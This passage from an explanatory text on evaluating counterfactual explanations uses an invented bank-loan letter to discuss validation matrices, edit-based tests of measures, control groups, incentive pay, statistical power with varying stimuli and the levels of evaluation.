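| A friendly letter made them try harder | Send another group an equally friendly letter without the counterfactual |

Recruiting another thousand people for the same quiz would not settle any of these questions. Mukundan and colleagues point out that when two accounts imply the same observations, collecting more observations of that kind cannot help us decide between them.

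### Two constructs and two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe every test as combining a trait (the construct) with a method. A high correlation between two questionnaires can therefore come from related constructs or from the shared format. To separate these two causes, Campbell and Fiske measure several constructs by several methods and compare all the correlations.

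In an invented example, 200 volunteers read letters from the bank, and a researcher takes four measurements of each person:

- Understanding by task: correct predictions for 20 new applicants.
- Understanding by questionnaire: agreement with statements such as "I could predict what the bank would decide about someone else".
- Satisfaction by task: how many further letters of the same kind the person opens when reading them is optional.
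- Satisfaction by questionnaire: agreement with statements such as "I am happy with this explanation".

The table shows two invented sets of correlations that the researcher might find.

| Measurements compared | What they share | Separate constructs | Shared method only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding task, understanding questionnaire | Construct | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Satisfaction task, satisfaction questionnaire | Construct | 0.50 | 0.12 |
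| Understanding task, satisfaction task | Method | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Understanding questionnaire, satisfaction questionnaire | Method | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Understanding task, satisfaction questionnaire | Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Understanding questionnaire, satisfaction task | Neither | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, two measurements of one construct should correlate clearly above zero. Second, they should correlate more than measurements that share neither construct nor method. Third, they should correlate more than measurements of different constructs by the same method. Fourth, the constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher compares. The "separate constructs" column meets the first three. The fourth needs at least three constructs, because two have only one relation between them and so form no pattern.

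In the "shared method only" column, the two measurements of understanding correlate at 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people. The questionnaires could correlate at 0.80 because some people tick high numbers whatever the question, and the tasks at 0.45 because diligent people answer more carefully and also read more letters. A researcher who used only the questionnaires might have concluded that understanding makes people satisfied.

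Some of the four measurements could still be valid despite these numbers. For example, the prediction task might measure understanding well even if people judge their own understanding badly. The researcher should also calculate the correlations separately for each kind of letter, because pooling the groups can inflate them, as it may have done in VanNostrand and colleagues' study.

Real matrices often look like the bad column. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated their peers and took a word-association test. The peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with the peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word-association test of courtesy.

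Studies of explanations seldom collect a whole matrix. Naveed and colleagues measured six qualities of explanations for fake-review detection, all by questionnaire. After allowing for measurement error, satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99. This could mean that satisfaction and felt understanding are nearly the same thing, or that participants rated all six qualities from one overall impression, and telling which would require a second method. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that the scales did not separate the qualities, and they treat differences between the scales as provisional. Only mental effort correlated weakly with the other qualities (0.21 to 0.35), but its scale ran in the opposite direction, and participants who overlooked this would weaken its correlations.

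The same approach has revealed problems in tests of AI systems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. One score meant to measure bias produced rankings closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. No benchmark had an established standard to check it against, so the paper compared each one with the whole group meant to measure the same concept. Researchers who study explanations also lack an agreed standard and could do the same.

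A matrix can also overstate validity if its methods are too similar. *Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026) reports correlations averaging 0.49 between different graders' scores for the same skill in using AI, compared with 0.08 between one grader's scores for different skills. These results meet the requirements, but the graders were three versions of an automated system. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum, with agreement between very similar methods at the reliability end. Agreement between three automated graders is closer to that end than agreement between a quiz and a questionnaire.

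### Altering the explanation on purpose

A researcher can also test a measure by editing explanations and watching the score. Chen and colleagues did this for language models that judge scientific claims, using one set of edits that should leave the verdict alone and another that should change it. Verdicts either change or stay the same, but a rating or an average quiz score always moves a little, so a study of explanations needs a margin $\delta$, fixed in advance. For a measure $m$, an explanation $e$ and an edited version $e'$, the two quantities become

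$$S=\Pr\bigl[\,|m(e')-m(e)|\le\delta\,\bigr]\ \text{for irrelevant edits},$$

$$R=\Pr\bigl[\,m(e')\ \text{moves the right way by more than}\ \delta\,\bigr]\ \text{for relevant edits}.$$

A study should report $S$ and $R$ separately, because two measures with opposite faults can have the same average of 0.5. A measure that gives every letter a 5 has a perfect $S$ and an $R$ of zero, while a measure that moves in the right direction after every relevant edit, but also moves after every harmless edit, has a perfect $R$ and an $S$ of zero. A wider margin raises $S$ and lowers $R$, so two measures are comparable only at a similar $S$.

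The bank's letter shows how two common computed scores would fare as measures of how well a letter explains the refusal:

| Edit to the letter with counterfactual A | A good measure should | Flip rate | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An extra $5,000 a year" replaces "$5,000 more income" | Stay put | Stays put | Stays put |
| $48,000 replaces $50,000, which makes the letter false | Fall | Falls | Improves |
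| $200,000 replaces $50,000, which is true but far from the threshold | Fall | Stays put | Worsens |
| The letter adds "with your two cards and five years in the job unchanged" | Rise | Stays put | Stays put |

The false letter scores better on proximity because $48,000 is closer to the applicant's present income. Flip rate detects the falsehood but cannot distinguish a useful target from an absurd one. Neither measure changes when the letter states what it holds fixed. To test ratings, a researcher would give each version to a different group, since a person who saw two versions could guess the purpose of the study. Ratings might well stay the same when the figure is changed to $48,000, because readers cannot check it against the model.

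Whether an edit is relevant depends on the construct being measured. Making a letter more polite should not raise understanding scores, but it may properly raise satisfaction scores.

Researchers also have to check that the edits do what they are meant to do. Chen and colleagues asked three people to label every edit and set a minimum agreement of 0.75. In an early batch, a program had padded sentences with phrases like "as is often observed", which were meant as filler. For 67% of these 46 items, most annotators thought the padded sentence made a different claim. With the bank's letters, the researcher can run the model to check whether a target is true, and can give a pilot group a prediction test to find out whether the sentence about cards helps. If the researcher used ratings instead of a prediction test, and then used the result to validate ratings, the test would be circular.

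### Control groups, pay and preregistration

Each control group rules out different rival explanations. As in the drink-driving experiment, one group could see only the decision and another only the feature that counted against the applicant. A third group could read that "a customer with $50,000, five years in the job and two cards got a loan". This group would have the same facts as the readers of counterfactual A, so any remaining difference between the two groups would come from presenting the facts as a change to the applicant's own case. For a bank deciding what to send, the most useful comparison is with the reason codes it sends now.

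A control group can also get help from outside the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that participants may use AI tools without permission and that a model may change during a study. Someone taking the bank's quiz online could paste the examples into a chatbot and ask for the rule. A researcher can discourage this by testing people in person, or at least ask them afterwards whether they did it. The researcher should also keep the bank's model fixed throughout the study.

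Payment affects what a prediction score means. A bonus for correct answers shows what people can learn when they try, and a refused applicant may try less hard, or much harder. It is also possible to pay for honest uncertainty, which would avoid the trouble with "don't know" answers in the drink-driving experiment. Participants state a probability $p$ that the bank approves, and receive

$$1-(p-y)^2$$

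dollars, where $y$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Someone who believes that approval is 70% likely expects $0.79 for answering 0.7 and only $0.70 for claiming certainty. For any belief, the honest answer has the highest expected payment.

A bonus can't reward correct ratings, because ratings have no correct answer. When a study tests advice, the bonus can recreate a pressure that the model doesn't account for. For example, Upadhyay and colleagues paid participants more for faster plans in their course-planning task.

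Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. For a counterfactual study, the plan should include the claim, the main measure, the rules for excluding people and the result that would count against the claim. It should also specify whether the researchers will reverse any scale, which Liedeker and colleagues left unclear. Chen and colleagues set their minimum level of agreement beforehand and dropped the two kinds of edit that fell below it.

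The 2026 guidelines also recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. A simple comparison of two groups then needs about 70% more participants to keep the same 80% chance of detecting an effect. The larger sample seems worthwhile for a claim that counterfactuals in general improve understanding, but excessive for a pilot.

### Why more participants may not be enough

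Explanations vary, just as participants do. If a study uses 12 letters from each of two methods, one method may do better only because its 12 letters happened to be easy. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that conventional power calculations are wrong for such designs because they leave out this variation.

Suppose each method has its own $n$ participants and $m$ letters, and each participant reads $k$ of the letters, with every letter read equally often. If $\sigma_P$, $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations due to participants, letters and everything else, the standard error of the difference between the methods' average scores is

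$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{nk}\right)}.$$

More participants shrink the first and last terms but not $\sigma_E^2/m$. Take invented values of 15, 10 and 20 points on a 100-point test, with each person reading 12 letters:

| Participants per method | Distinct letters per method | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 5.2 |
| 500 | 12 | 4.2 |
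| 50 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 500 | 100 | 1.7 |

An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the usual significance threshold requires a standard error of about 1.8. With 12 letters per method, no number of participants would make the standard error that small. Using 100 letters with the original 50 people helps more than recruiting ten times as many people, and no participant has to read more. Having both methods explain the same refusals also helps, because differences in case difficulty then cancel out.

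For the same reason, recruiting more raters would not have helped Liedeker and colleagues much, because they had at most 30 explanations per dataset. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications use new stimuli as well as new people, and often more stimuli than the original. If a second laboratory reuses the same 12 letters, it may get the same result only because of the particular letters the first laboratory happened to choose.

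### A contract for the bank's letter

Even a well-designed study can't test a letter whose meaning is unclear. *Counterfactuals Without Worlds*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that many counterfactual explanations are "not false so much as under-specified". They may leave open which alternatives were possible, hold fixed a feature that would in fact change, or ignore the person and the institution for whom the advice is supposed to be useful. The paper proposes a "counterfactual contract" with six fields. For the applicant with (45, 5, 2), the invented bank could fill it in like this:

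| Field | Question | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Which outcome, as opposed to which other? | Refusal at a score of 4.5, as opposed to approval of the same loan at 5.0 or more |
| Modal space | Which alternatives count as possible? | Profiles she could reach within a year, with a whole number of cards |
| Causal commitments | What else changes when a feature changes? | A new employer resets her years in the job to zero. A raise from her present employer or a cancelled card changes no other feature |
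| Admissible actions | What may the advice ask of her? | Asking for a raise, cancelling a card or waiting. Not changing her name or borrowing elsewhere |
| Stability of the decision rule | How long will the rule hold? | The bank will apply today's formula to her next application for six months |
| Answerability | What does the bank owe her, and for what purpose? | Approval if she returns in time with a qualifying profile, and a named employee who will correct errors in her record |

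Writing the entries exposes conflicts that are hidden in counterfactual A. The modal space covers a year, but the bank guarantees its formula for only six months, so a raise after nine months might come too late. The bank would have to extend the guarantee or shorten the period covered by the modal space.

Wachter and colleagues left the range of possibilities a counterfactual may consider to be settled case by case. They suggested that a counterfactual could combine a change in income with a change in career to describe a realistic possibility. But as *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) explains, a list of permitted changes doesn't specify how a change in one feature affects the features that depend on it.

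The last field matters because people use explanations for different purposes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestation, which aims to change a past one. If the bank owes the applicant only recourse, giving her a target income may be enough. If it also owes her a chance to contest the refusal, the letter has to mention the two cards on her record so that she can challenge the error if she holds only one.

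*Counterfactuals Without Worlds* treats the six fields as separable, so a reviewer can ask for evidence on each. An employment record can show whether changing employers resets the years in the job, but not whether the bank will keep its formula. A completed contract also doesn't show that applicants understand the letter. A letter with all six entries would be long, and if the bank sends a shorter version, a study of understanding has to test that version.

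### Which level of evaluation fits the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that an evaluation should match the contribution a paper claims. They distinguish three levels of evaluation: functionally grounded, which uses no people; human-grounded, which gives people simplified tasks; and application-grounded, which tests explanations in real use. *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists three typical simplified tasks: choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output, and working out what change would produce a different output.

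| Level | Example for the bank | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| No people | Run the model on (50, 5, 2) and on every closer profile | Counterfactual A is true and is the nearest one under the stated distance |
| Simple tasks with people | Volunteers read letters, then predict decisions about new applicants | Comparable readers can learn this much about the rule under these conditions |
| Real tasks | Refused applicants receive different letters at random, and the bank records what follows | This kind of letter changes how often applicants dispute errors, get approved or repay |

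The course-planning task falls between the last two levels, because its participants made realistic plans for imaginary students.

The best test depends on the claim, and it isn't always real use. If more applicants were approved after receiving counterfactual B (one card fewer), the bank would have strong evidence that the letter helps people get loans. A careful prediction test would be better evidence for a claim about understanding. Testing a claim that new software finds the nearest counterfactual faster requires no participants.

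### The cost of testing every method

One objection is that doing all this for every new method would cost too much. Brughmans and colleagues compared ten algorithms on 40 datasets. Testing each of those 400 combinations on a separate group of 50 people would take 20,000 participants. At the £2.75 per person that Liedeker and colleagues paid, participant fees alone would come to £55,000, and changing a setting in one algorithm would make some of the results out of date.

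Different methods can share much of the evidence, however. If two programs both produce counterfactual A, readers receive the same letter, so the researcher needs to test it only once. More generally, a study can establish how people respond to a kind of explanation, such as one to three changes to familiar features, and researchers can rely on its findings for later methods whose output falls within that range. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) likewise states that evaluation without people works best once someone has validated the class of model with people.

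Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a way to organise the sharing, which *Explanation from Specification* (2020) describes. Researchers would fill in a table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and performance in the cells. A few underlying properties might account for most of the table, such as whether a task requires knowledge of one decision or of the whole model, how expert the users are, and how an explanation groups information. If three such factors explained a table of 20 tasks and 30 methods exactly, it would depend on

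$$3\times(20+30-3)=141$$

independent numbers, so researchers could in principle work out the other cells without measuring all 600. Real measurements contain error and would require more. That a few factors are enough is also only a hypothesis, and the opposite effects of diversity on ratings for mushrooms and obesity are a reason for caution.

Shared evidence can also become outdated as methods change. Suppose a study finds that people learn more from letters with fewer changes, and programmers then design software to minimise the number of changes. The software may start to produce letters with one enormous change, which no participant in the original study saw. Testing a small sample of each new method's letters on people would reveal this and cost far less than a full study. A laboratory that cannot afford this test can still publish its flip rates and distances, as long as it claims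 nothing about what readers understand.
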